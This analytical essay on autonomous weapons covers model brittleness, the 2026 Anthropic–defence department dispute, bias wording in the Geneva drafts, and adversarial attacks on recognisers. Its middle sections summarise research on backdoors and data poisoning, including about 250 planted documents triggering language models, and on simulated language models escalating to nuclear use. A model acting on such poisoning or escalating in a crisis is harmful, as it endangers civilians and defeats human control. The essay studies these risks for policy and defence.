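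Ukraine has also shown that frequent updates can limit brittleness. Bondar describes a preference for small models that are trained on small datasets, run on inexpensive chips and can be retrained quickly. When the enemy changes its vehicles, developers can produce a new version. However, each version needs new testing, and developers have little time for it in wartime. Limited testing is easier to accept while a pilot chooses every target.

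### Language models and the Anthropic dispute

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could take on more of that choice. They might read sensor reports, interpret a commander's written instructions and propose or select targets. The wording of a request is one of the conditions that can change for these models. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth tested this in 2024 by asking five models to respond in their own words to a simulated military crisis. The models' answers differed in meaning from one run to the next. For most of the models, rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning could change the answers more than the randomness developers build into the output.

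Those models are now old, but an early 2026 experiment with newer ones found another kind of sensitivity. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would not have expected that escalation. Since nobody dies in a simulation, the results are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis, and the experiment did not test target recognition.

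In February 2026, a public dispute arose over whether such models are reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied them to the US defence department for tasks such as intelligence analysis, but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the company to drop both limits, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that the most advanced AI systems of the day were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger both American troops and civilians.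 He added that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

Earlier on 26 February, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Parnell wanted permission for "all lawful purposes" and argued that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. But Anthropic said, according to Fortune (2026), that the department's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on excluding the two uses.

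The two sides were therefore arguing about different things. The department argued that the law, not the supplier, should set the limits on a military tool. Parnell did not claim that Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. The department's argument is a serious one, since a commander cannot plan an operation around software whose maker may object to it. But a formally lawful use can still depend on an error rate that nobody has measured, and a developer probably knows more than its customer about how a model fails.

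Amodei's statement included no error rates either, so it is an informed judgement rather than a test result. It also concerned general-purpose models, so little can be inferred from it about a naval gun with a few fixed rules or a small recogniser trained on vehicles. Developers have released stronger models since February, and better general ability makes some errors rarer. But testers would still have to try a new model on civilian objects, in the conditions where an army means to use it, to show that it can select targets safely.

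Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, would go further than Anthropic. She argued in late 2025 that governments should prohibit generative AI from controlling any weapon, because language models too often make things up. This argument supports a temporary limit better than a permanent ban, because developers may be able to reduce the error rate.

The US government responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI, a rival, announced its own agreement with the department, according to the report by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) on the Geneva session of March 2026. Courts have since disagreed about the designation. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* covers an August ruling in Anthropic's favour, but *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that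 a federal appeals court upheld the label on 25 September, with one judge dissenting. The designation is about what the government may do to a supplier, and upholding it does not affect how reliable the models are.

### Data bias and unintended bias in the Geneva drafts

Delegations in Geneva discuss much of this as bias. In statistics, bias is error that leans in one direction, such as when a recogniser wrongly matches pickup trucks more often than cars. In the talks, the word also covers discrimination, such as when a system misidentifies people of one ethnic group more often than others. Both can come from unrepresentative data. Encode Justice (2024), a campaign group, distinguished bias that exists in society and passes into the data, bias from a system's technical limits, and bias that emerges over time. The group included a model's gradual decay as the world changes, which engineers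 would call distribution shift.

The wording on bias has changed several times. In 2023 Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico were among the states that wanted strong language on bias, and Mexico asked for measures to prevent it, not merely mitigate it. That year's report from the CCW GGE on LAWS encouraged states to "reduce unintended bias" in AI capabilities. The Group's draft of 18 December 2025 was broader, and called on states to "prevent and mitigate" unintended bias as far as they could, including any in their data sets. According to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that he had replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" and had removed the mention of AI models so that states would not consider those alone. The loss of "detect" is unfortunate from an engineering point of view, because developers cannot correct a shortcut they have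 not found.

By September 2026 AI models were back in the text. The Group discussed the provision as paragraph 41 of the 5 June draft, with the Chair's August suggestions. Judging by comments in the United Nations transcript, the provision recommended that states take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias as much as possible, including bias in data sets and AI models. India supported it because, together with the next paragraph, on automation bias, it covered errors from algorithms, data and the way people work with machines. Chile read it as a duty of diligence, not a guarantee that states would eliminate all bias. Turkey also accepted it, but did not want it to discourage the development of AI that keeps working when the enemy jams communications.

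The United States objected that the paragraph was outside the scope of the Group's discussions because it was tied neither to the use of autonomous weapons nor to humanitarian law. It proposed limiting the measures to bias that may increase the risk that a weapon will identify, select and engage civilians or civilian objects. It also wanted to delete "prevent", which it thought added nothing to "mitigate". It considered "as much as possible" unwarranted while state practice was still at an early stage, and wanted to delete that too. The American text was wider in one respect, because it added other technological components to data sets and AI models and so would have covered a badly calibrated infrared camera.

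It makes sense to link bias to civilian harm, because every recogniser has some bias and much of it is harmless or even useful. A weapon that misses more tanks in fog than in sunshine is biased, but its owner only loses an opportunity to attack, and the errors do not directly endanger civilians. Engineers may also deliberately bias a recogniser against identifying as a target anything that might be an ambulance. A paragraph about bias in general does not help states decide which of these errors deserve attention.

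The American wording would nevertheless have left out some dangerous errors. Soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered are not civilians, but the law protects them from attack. An image-recognition system trained mostly on pictures of fighting men might misidentify an injured soldier lying on the ground. The wording would also have excluded friendly forces, such as the crew of the Tornado that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003. A reference to everyone the law protects from attack would have kept the connection to humanitarian law and covered the wounded, but it would still have excluded friendly troops.

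Other states wanted a firmer text. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine asked for "must" in place of "should" because it regards reducing bias as one of the precautions in attack the law already requires. This reasoning also answers the American objection that the paragraph had no connection to humanitarian law. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible", which would have brought the wording closer to the existing rules on precautions. Mexico cited possible bias in algorithms as one reason it called for realistic tests. Italy thought people need to understand how a system reaches its results before they can identify its biases.

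Stop Killer Robots asked in March for the term "algorithmic bias" and warned that developers can reduce bias but not eliminate it. In September it argued that the answer to discriminatory errors must include a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a prohibition would remove the risk that a weapon misidentifies someone because of their skin colour, clothing or disability, but a weapon aimed at vehicles could still mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

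None of the proposals dealt with the mix of military and civilian objects. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, the recogniser has the same error rates everywhere, yet two thirds of its matches are wrong in the place with few military vehicles. Removing bias from its training data would not change that. A state could reduce the danger only with a far more accurate recogniser, a person who checks each match, or a rule against using the weapon where nearly everything it might find is civilian.

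## Vulnerability to an adversary

An enemy can also create the conditions in which a weapon fails. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can deliberately exploit, whereas brittleness can cause a weapon to fail by chance, for example when it snows on the day of an attack. An adversary looks for a vulnerability, exploits it until engineers fix it, and then looks for another.

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how American marines spent six days walking around a camera system so that engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day the engineers challenged them to reach it undetected. All eight marines managed it, and they needed no technical knowledge to guess what its training had not covered. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

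Ordinary tests reveal little about how a weapon will perform against an enemy who can choose the situations it faces. Testers estimate an average failure rate, Σ P(s) · f(s), where P(s) is the probability of situation s and f(s) is the probability that the weapon fails in it. If an enemy can bring about any situation in a set A, the failure rate can be as high as the largest f(s) in A. Suppose a recognition system always fails in 10 of 10,000 equally likely situations and never in the others. In random trials it fails once in 1,000 on average, but an enemy who can reproduce one of the ten can make it fail every time. The 3/n rule for tests without failures doesn't help here, because it is valid only if nobody chooses the trials.

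The main kinds of attack differ in what they demand of the attacker and in what they do to the weapon.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Usual effect | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A strong enough transmitter within range | Loss of contact or position | Resistant antennas, cable links, on-board guidance |
| False navigation signals | A convincing imitation of satellite signals | Misdirection | Encrypted signals, motion sensors, comparison with terrain |
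| Altered inputs | Control over part of what the sensor observes | Missed targets or wrong matches | Several kinds of sensor, training on altered images |
| Corrupted training data | A way into the data before training | A hidden error, sometimes with a trigger | Records of where data came from, screening |
| Intrusion into software or suppliers | A flaw in the code or a compromised supplier | Loss, misdirection or disclosure | Authenticated updates, isolation of critical functions |
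| Capture or diversion | Possession of the weapon | Disclosure, or use by someone else | Encryption, erasable memory, access locks, export controls |

### False positions

Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are very weak when they arrive. A jammer on the ground can drown them out with noise, but the receiver then detects that it has lost its position. False signals are harder to detect because the receiver continues to calculate a position, but the wrong one. In 2013, with the owner's consent, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas used false signals to steer an 80-million-dollar yacht off course in the Mediterranean while its instruments showed it on its planned route.

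An attack that feeds a weapon false positioning signals undermines one of the limits that states have discussed for autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 called on states to limit these weapons to "a defined perimeter". A munition under such an attack may leave the perimeter while its software still places it inside. If it is designed to search for targets, it would search in the wrong area, perhaps for hours, whereas a guided shell would land in the wrong place once.

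Motion sensors offer a defence because they need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. If a cheap sensor's acceleration reading is off by a constant b, the error in position after t seconds is about ½bt². With b at 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. The munition can therefore keep navigating through a short loss of signal, but for a long search it needs another reference, such as a camera that compares the ground with a stored map, and an enemy can try to mislead the camera too.

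### Deceiving a recogniser

Small deliberate changes to an image can affect a recogniser's output much more than random changes of the same size. A simple recogniser might multiply each of d pixel values by a weight of size w, add up the results and report a match if the total is above some threshold. If dust changes every pixel by ε, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about εw√d. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can make all the changes move the total in the same direction, by εwd. In an image of a million pixels, the attacker's changes have a thousand times the effect of the random ones. Real recognisers are more complicated, but Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in 2014 that many of them respond to small changes in a similar way.

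Attackers in the field have to alter a physical object rather than the pixels of an image, and the alteration must survive changes in distance, angle and light. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier misclassified it as a different sign in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, they knew the classifier's parameters, and the classifier only had to label a sign that they had already cropped out of the picture.

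Commercial products have turned out to be harder to fool. In a 2025 study, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition in production cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function, but overall success was much lower than earlier work had suggested. A major reason was that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. An attacker has to fool such a car continuously to hide a sign, but a fake sign needs to work only for a moment. The same design in a weapon would make tanks harder to hide but false targets more persistent, which would put civilians at greater risk.

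In a 2026 experiment more relevant to weapons, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that made drones following a person misjudge the distance and fly nearer. It worked on commercial drones, including models from DJI and HoverAir, and brought them close enough to be caught or to crash. This is stronger evidence than a test on photographs because the deception held while the drones kept moving and taking new pictures.

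None of these tests involved a weapon. A munition may combine a camera with infrared or radar, and a pattern that works on one sensor often has no effect on another. It may also approach from an angle that nobody prepared for. On the other hand, an army has more money and time than a university laboratory, and it can try again with every munition that arrives. The experiments show that physical deception of flying, camera-guided machines is possible, but their success rates are weak evidence of how often it would work in a war.

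People can be deceived too. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Such decoys are lawful ruses, and so is camouflage that confuses software. It is unlawful to kill, injure or capture an enemy by pretending to have protected status, but a weapon programmed to spare anything resembling an ambulance gives an unscrupulous enemy a reason to break this rule. If engineers respond by loosening that restriction, the weapon is more likely to attack real ambulances.

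### Corrupted data and compromised software

An attacker who can alter the training data can train a hidden failure into the system. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a recogniser that read ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit sign. Normal tests would not have revealed this, because none of the test images had the note. The attacker may not need to control much of the data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The effect was harmless, and nobody has shown that the number holds for military recognisers, but the study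 is a reason not to rely on the size of a data set for protection.

Developers can record where each training image came from and restrict who may add to the collection. This is difficult with battlefield footage because it shows the enemy's own forces. If an army retrains its image-recognition system every month on pictures of enemy vehicles, the enemy can influence the training data, for example by parading decoys that tired analysts label as real.

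Attacks on software can disable equipment far from the front. About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces also used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Intruders may prefer to intercept data rather than disable equipment. In 2009 American officials admitted that militants in Iraq had watched unencrypted video from Predator drones using software that cost 26 dollars.

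Attackers can also reach a weapon through its suppliers. In 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second too long. The cause was a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. Someone had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust before inserting the backdoor. A weapon contains thousands of pieces of code that its manufacturer did not write, and a patient state could try the same with any of them.

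The networks of separate sensors and launchers that Sari discusses in EJIL: Talk! give an attacker more components to target. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each of 20 components, independently, and that compromising any one of them is enough to mislead the weapon. The attacker's chance of success is then 33%. If the network requires two particular sensors to agree, the chance of compromising both is only 0.04%, as long as they don't run the same faulty software.

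### Capture and diversion

In December 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran almost undamaged. Iran claimed to have brought it down electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Either way, Iran was able to study the aircraft and later displayed copies of it.

Capture matters more for a weapon with a learned recogniser. An adversary who extracts its parameters can test deceptive patterns on an exact copy, as often as necessary and without risk. The laboratory attacks assumed full knowledge of the recogniser. Lack of that knowledge is the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and capture removes it. Any pattern that works will also work on every other munition with the same parameters. Armies have to expect that some munitions will be captured. In the earlier example of 1,000 munitions with a 5% dud rate, about 50 would lie unexploded near the enemy after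 one campaign. Engineers can encrypt the parameters or have the munition erase them, but a damaged munition may fail to do so.

Diversion is the transfer of a weapon to someone other than its intended recipient, through theft, corruption or unauthorised resale. Autonomy makes a stolen weapon more useful. A thief needs a control station and a trained pilot to use a remotely piloted drone, but may need only a launcher and a search area to use a munition that finds its own targets. Locks that require a code can prevent unauthorised use for a while, though less reliably against a government with a good laboratory. The new owner may also use the munition in places and against objects it has not been tested for.

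### How jamming pushes armed forces towards autonomy

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and reported that Russia had roughly one major electronic warfare system for every ten kilometres of front. The link between a drone and its pilot can also fail without enemy action. When the Starlink satellite network failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, reported that it was down along the entire front. Ukrainian developers have written software that takes over for the last part of the flight, because a drone that depends on a pilot is useless when the link fails.

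Engineers have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can land or destroy itself, which lets an enemy defeat it with a jammer. It can continue towards a target that the operator had already selected, as most of the Ukrainian systems do. Or it can start to select targets on its own. If a weapon waits for human approval while the link works but attacks alone when it doesn't, an enemy can end human supervision by jamming the link. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 guards against this by prohibiting semi-autonomous drones that lose contact from engaging targets that no operator has selected.

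Autonomy also changes which attacks work. A weapon without a radio link is immune to jamming of that link, but it relies more heavily on its target recognition system, its data and its own estimate of its position, and nobody can call it back if one of them is wrong. The December draft called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Jamming removes the first option, so only an onboard mechanism, such as a timer, would still limit the harm.

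Fibre-optic drones weaken the argument that jamming leaves armies no choice but to use autonomous target selection. Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have flown drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the range to some tens of kilometres at most, which makes these drones unsuitable for long-range strikes or large swarms.

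This need explains why Turkey said in the September 2026 debate on bias that the measures should not discourage AI models resilient to jamming. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey put this reservation on record but did not ask for an amendment. Reducing bias is compatible with resisting jamming, and a model that works without contact with an operator needs more checking for bias, because nobody can correct its errors in flight. Turkey's concern would be stronger against a rule that required large, varied data sets for every update, because small models that developers retrain quickly on footage from one stretch of front might not meet it.

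### What states have accepted on security and proliferation

States agreed on a text about hostile interference years before they agreed on a definition of the weapons. Under principle (f) of the guiding principles in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019), states should consider physical security, safeguards "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation "when developing or acquiring new weapons systems". Principle (g) adds that risk assessments and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. A summary by SIPRI shows that the references to terrorists and proliferation were already in the ten "possible" principles of 2018.

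In a paper for the advocacy group Article 36, *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Richard Moyes argued that principle (f) merely asks states to control access to their weapons and could apply to any weapon system. He also called the mention of terrorist groups a step backwards, since any party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror. The first criticism is largely right. A state could comply by considering the risks and then doing nothing. The principle also applies only to developing and acquiring weapons, with no mention of selling them or of protecting them once they are in service, when an enemy first has the chance to study them. Still, data spoofing is a more serious problem for a weapon that acts on its own data than for a rifle, so the principle is less generic than Moyes suggested.

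Later texts did not build on it. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2022) reaffirmed earlier documents in general terms and added nothing on security. The draft of December 2025 did not mention hacking, spoofing, terrorists or proliferation. One of its measures was to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, but this does not cover changes made by a human intruder.

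On 3 September 2026 Armenia welcomed much of the revised draft report but, according to the United Nations transcript, wished it had addressed the responsible transfer of these technologies and the risk of diversion. It asked the Group to take this up in future work. Armenian forces faced imported weapons with autonomous functions in 2020, when Azerbaijan used Israeli-made loitering munitions against them.

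The paragraph on manufacture and transfer had just been removed from the draft, but keeping it would not have met Armenia's concern about diversion. In the December version, that paragraph dealt with weapons that nobody can use lawfully, while diversion mostly concerns weapons that were lawful in the hands of the first owner. The same version allowed states to keep small numbers of prohibited systems for training and for developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted any future instrument to spell out such exceptions. The exceptions have a sound technical purpose, because engineers need samples of a weapon to find ways of stopping it.

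The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to take measures against diversion, but the United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey have not joined it. New rules on transferring autonomous weapons will probably take time. The Review Conference in November 2026 did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

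### Whether patching can keep pace

Some attacks have lasting remedies. Encryption would have kept the Predator video from the militants in Iraq. The American research agency DARPA went further by using mathematical proofs to rule out whole classes of error in critical parts of the control software for the Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. In 2015 it gave a team of hackers six weeks and unusually broad access, but they failed to take control of the aircraft. A single update can also repair every weapon in a fleet.

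Recognisers are much harder to secure, because nobody can define exactly what counts as a truck and then prove that the software meets that definition. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences against altered inputs and got around all of them by designing an attack for each. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues showed that a Go program which plays badly by ordinary standards could beat the superhuman KataGo in more than 97% of games by exploiting a blind spot. A year later, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of removing the blind spot. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. The attackers in these Go studies could play as many practice games as they liked. An army cannot practise this way against an unfamiliar munition, at least until it captures one.

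Defenders have less time to adapt in war than in a laboratory. In written testimony to the US Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and only 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Excalibur is not an autonomous weapon, but the speed of the decline is relevant to any system that an enemy can observe every day.

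Patching can be worthwhile even if the enemy keeps finding new weaknesses. If the enemy needs *a* days to find one after each update, and the defenders need *d* days to notice it, correct it, test the correction and install it, the weapon is open to attack for a share d/(a + d) of the time. When *a* is six weeks, defenders who respond in two weeks leave the weapon exposed 25% of the time, and those who take three months leave it exposed 68% of the time. The quickest way to shorten *d* is to test less, which increases the risk of ordinary errors. Munitions that have been in a depot for years, or that a government has sold abroad, may not get the update.

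How much this exposure matters depends on what a successful attack on the weapon does. An army can tolerate a munition that enemies can often cause to miss, as it already tolerates jammed shells, but one that they can redirect at a bus is much harder to tolerate, even if the weakness lasts only two weeks. Engineers can make this less likely by having the weapon hold its fire whenever its sensors disagree or its position is in doubt. Enemies would then learn to create doubt because it is an easy way to stop an attack, and commanders who see their munitions give up day after day would be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

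## Does lawful use require predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability?

Before launching a weapon, a commander has to judge whether the attack will be lawful, even though an enemy might deceive the weapon or a change in the weather might make it fail. If the weapon hits a bus, investigators have to find out why. In September 2026 Pakistan argued in Geneva that neither commanders nor investigators can do this properly unless autonomous weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Other governments replied that the law does not set those conditions, that the terms have no agreed meaning, or that no complex machine could fully meet those conditions.

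### What traceability and explainability mean

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the data, design decisions and events that led to a system's output. Explainability is the degree to which engineers can give other people understandable reasons for that output.

Delegations used the idea of tracing in different ways. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 2 September, the United Kingdom pointed out that "traceable", in technical use, generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its decisions, rather than following a weapon back to the person accountable for it. That morning India had expressed reservations about "traceable" because the term had no common interpretation. In the same statement, however, India used tracing in the sense of tracking where weapons are, asking states to trace them and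 keep records so that terrorists could not acquire them.

Suppose a loitering munition destroys a farm truck. Its learned recogniser scored the truck 0.93, and the munition attacks anything above 0.90. If the army has kept the image, the software version and the mission settings, an engineer can rerun the image through that version and get 0.93 again. Training records show which pictures the recogniser learned from. The army can therefore trace the strike, but it cannot yet explain it, because the score comes from millions of parameters acting together.

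One common way to look for an explanation is to cover a small patch of the picture, run the recogniser again and see how far the score falls. For patch i, the change is

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ),

where f is the recogniser, x the original picture and x₋ᵢ the picture with that patch covered. If covering the truck's canvas roof lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.55, and covering the wheels changes almost nothing, the roof was probably decisive. Engineers can then check whether other trucks with canvas roofs also score too high.

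Such explanations can mislead. A picture with a grey square in the middle is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change may come from the square itself. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several popular methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some methods produced nearly the same highlights after the researchers replaced the network's trained parameters with random ones. An investigator could find such a picture convincing but learn nothing from it about the weapon.

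A weapon can also be explainable without being traceable. Anyone can read the hand-written rules of a munition that attacks radars within a certain range of frequencies. But if it keeps no record of the signal it received, nobody may be able to tell afterwards which of several emitters set it off. The United Kingdom would have preferred to mention only explainability because it considered the two ideas so closely related. That would have shortened the text but left out the record-keeping that investigators most need.

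### Pakistan's argument

On 2 September, delegations debated paragraph 40(c) of the 5 June draft, with the Chair's August suggestions. Judging by the wording that delegations read out, the paragraph recommended that states ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's argument for keeping all four words was as follows.

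1. Paragraph 36 of the draft asks people to determine, on the basis of anticipated effects, that the use of a weapon will comply with humanitarian law.
2. They can do so only if they can anticipate the system's behaviour, so it must be predictable.
3. Their judgement means something only if the system consistently behaves that way, so it must be reliable.
4. Paragraph 44 requires individual accountability and paragraph 47 effective investigation. Nobody can establish these after a strike unless engineers have made the system traceable and explainable.
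5. Each of the four concepts therefore has its own purpose, and together they connect human judgement before an attack with accountability after it.

Brazil similarly derived predictability and reliability from the legal need to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and considered traceability and explainability fundamental to accountability. The ICRC called all four "bridging concepts" because they help users comply with the law, in particular by letting them anticipate and limit what a weapon does. Ireland said that specialists in several disciplines know the terms well, and that it was vital to keep them in the text so that future negotiators could take them up.

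In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, saying that any responsible person in the chain of command would want them. It did not mention traceability or explainability. An army at war has a more immediate interest in knowing what its weapons will do than in being able to account for them later.

Pakistan took its premises from other paragraphs of the same draft, so a government that disputed those paragraphs did not have to accept the conclusion. The argument is stronger if existing law supports the premises too.

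### Forecasts and the law

Existing law requires forecasts. Under the proportionality rule in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must weigh the civilian harm that "may be expected" against the military advantage "anticipated". The United Kingdom cited this article the day before, according to the United Nations transcript. Singapore added that the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction. The ICRC said that, under existing rules, people who use a weapon must be able to foresee, direct and limit its effects.

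Israel agreed that commanders must make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information reasonably available to them, but it rejected Pakistan's conclusion that the law separately requires a weapon's effects to be capable of being anticipated. The United States denied any abstract duty to understand a weapon but was willing to work with some of the disputed terms if the text explained how they relate to distinction, proportionality and precautions.

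Israel is right that a careful estimate can be lawful and still turn out wrong, but a commander needs some evidence to make an estimate at all. Suppose a munition has a probability p of hitting a bus with 20 people on board instead of its target, and that everyone on the bus would die. The expected number of deaths is then 20p. After 3,000 relevant trials without a failure, a commander can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%, which puts the expected number below about 0.02. A commander with only 30 such trials can be 95% confident only that p is below about 10%, so the expected number could be as high as two. Even after using all the available information, the second commander cannot tell whether the attack carries a negligible risk to civilians or two expected deaths, and so can hardly weigh that harm against the military advantage.

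Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to avoid or minimise civilian harm. If the second commander has another weapon whose effects are much better known, this duty is a strong reason to use it. The duty gives less guidance when there is no alternative, because the Protocol does not specify how much uncertainty about the expected harm is too much.

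Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security jointly described predictability as an "implicit operational necessity". The duties of precaution and proportionality presume that people can foresee the effects of an attack, although no treaty makes predictability a separate rule. This formulation is better than either side's because it explains why the word is missing from the treaties without implying that commanders can do without predictability.

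The American objection is stronger against a duty to understand how a weapon works internally. A gunner can lawfully use a shell without knowing the chemistry of its fuse, because decades of firing have shown how such shells behave. But when a weapon recognises targets with machine-learning software, its test results may not hold in a new place. If engineers know that canvas roofs raise the software's target score, they can foresee errors in a farming district where nobody has tested the munition. Enough tests in that district would reveal the same problem, so explanations are useful for forecasting effects but not strictly necessary.

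### Consistent behaviour

Pakistan's argument that judgement requires reliability is weaker than its argument that judgement requires predictability. A commander can forecast the effects of an inconsistent weapon if its failure rate is known, as with a munition that has a known share of duds. Suppose tests show that a weapon hits the wrong vehicle in one strike out of five. A commander who plans to use it in a busy town can judge the expected harm quite well, and will normally have to conclude that the attack would be unlawful. The same weapon might be lawful to use far out at sea, where no civilians or civilian objects are within reach.

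Reliability therefore affects what people will conclude more than whether they can make the judgement. States still have good reason to ask for reliability, because they have little use for weapons that their own lawyers would nearly always have to rule out near civilians.

China proposed keeping "reliable" but deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", so that the text would respect different national circumstances and military contexts and not interfere in domestic affairs. Reliability is the property that weapon makers are most used to measuring. It would not have been enough on its own, because a munition can reliably follow a bad specification. For example, a munition designed to attack tracked vehicles will also hit bulldozers if its specification does not exclude them.

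### Accountability after a strike

Turkey questioned whether the law on accountability is clear enough to support the rest of the argument. It agreed that individuals can be criminally responsible for international crimes, but considered it unsettled who would be responsible, and on what factual basis, when a system identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. In den Bosch replied that the draft included traceability, predictability and reliability because of this difficulty, and referred to Pakistan's explanation.

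His reply deals with the factual basis. Records can show which area the commander chose, which test results the commander had seen and what the sensor detected, but courts and legislators have to decide how much knowledge or carelessness makes a commander guilty. Bangladesh, which wanted firm wording on individual accountability, made a similar distinction. It insisted that autonomy must not become a legal shield if the elements of a crime are present, but it did not ask for commanders or programmers to be automatically liable.

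Keeping records is harder for a munition than for an aircraft that returns to base, because the munition destroys itself and any images stored on board. It could transmit the decisive image before impact, but an enemy may be jamming the radio link, and a recorder that could survive the explosion would add weight and cost. The army can still easily preserve much of the evidence about the commander's decision at the launch site, including the software version, the target profile, the search area, the time of launch and the test results. Investigators would then know what the commander authorised and what risks the commander had been warned of, even if they never saw the last image.

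Utrecht University and its partner proposed adding to paragraph 47 that states should retain records, such as operational logs, sufficient to recount and review how the weapons functioned. Checking whether such logs exist is much easier for an official than deciding whether a weapon is "traceable". The proposal would also have addressed part of India's concern by specifying what the term would mean in practice.

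Explainability contributes less to a commander's accountability. A court would ask whether launching the munition was reasonable, given what the commander knew. It would seldom matter whether the truck's roof or its wheels had produced the score. Soldiers cannot fully explain their split-second perceptions either, and courts still judge what they did. France, which wanted to keep all four terms, accepted that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary in weapons that use machine learning.

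An explanation matters more for the next attack. Until engineers know why a munition attacked the farm truck, the army cannot tell whether this was a rare accident or every munition with the same parameters will attack trucks with canvas roofs. A commander who launched another hundred without trying to find out would struggle to claim that he or she had taken all feasible precautions. An explanation may also show whether the manufacturer overlooked an obvious flaw in its data.

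Even so, an attack is not unlawful just because nobody can reconstruct it. An ordinary artillery shell keeps no record of its flight, yet its use can be lawful. A state's inability to investigate a suspicious strike is a problem under its separate duties to investigate and punish violations. Pakistan therefore makes a good case for traceability as a condition of accountability, but not as a condition of every lawful strike. Its case for explainability is the weakest of the four.

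### Whether the terms are too vague

Russia wanted the terms defined before it would accept them. India did not know what "explainable" and "traceable" would involve in designing a weapon, but was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" if the Chair reformulated the paragraph. The United Arab Emirates supported aiming for an appropriate level of predictability and reliability, but warned against turning concepts that have no agreed technical or legal definition into absolute or uniform requirements.

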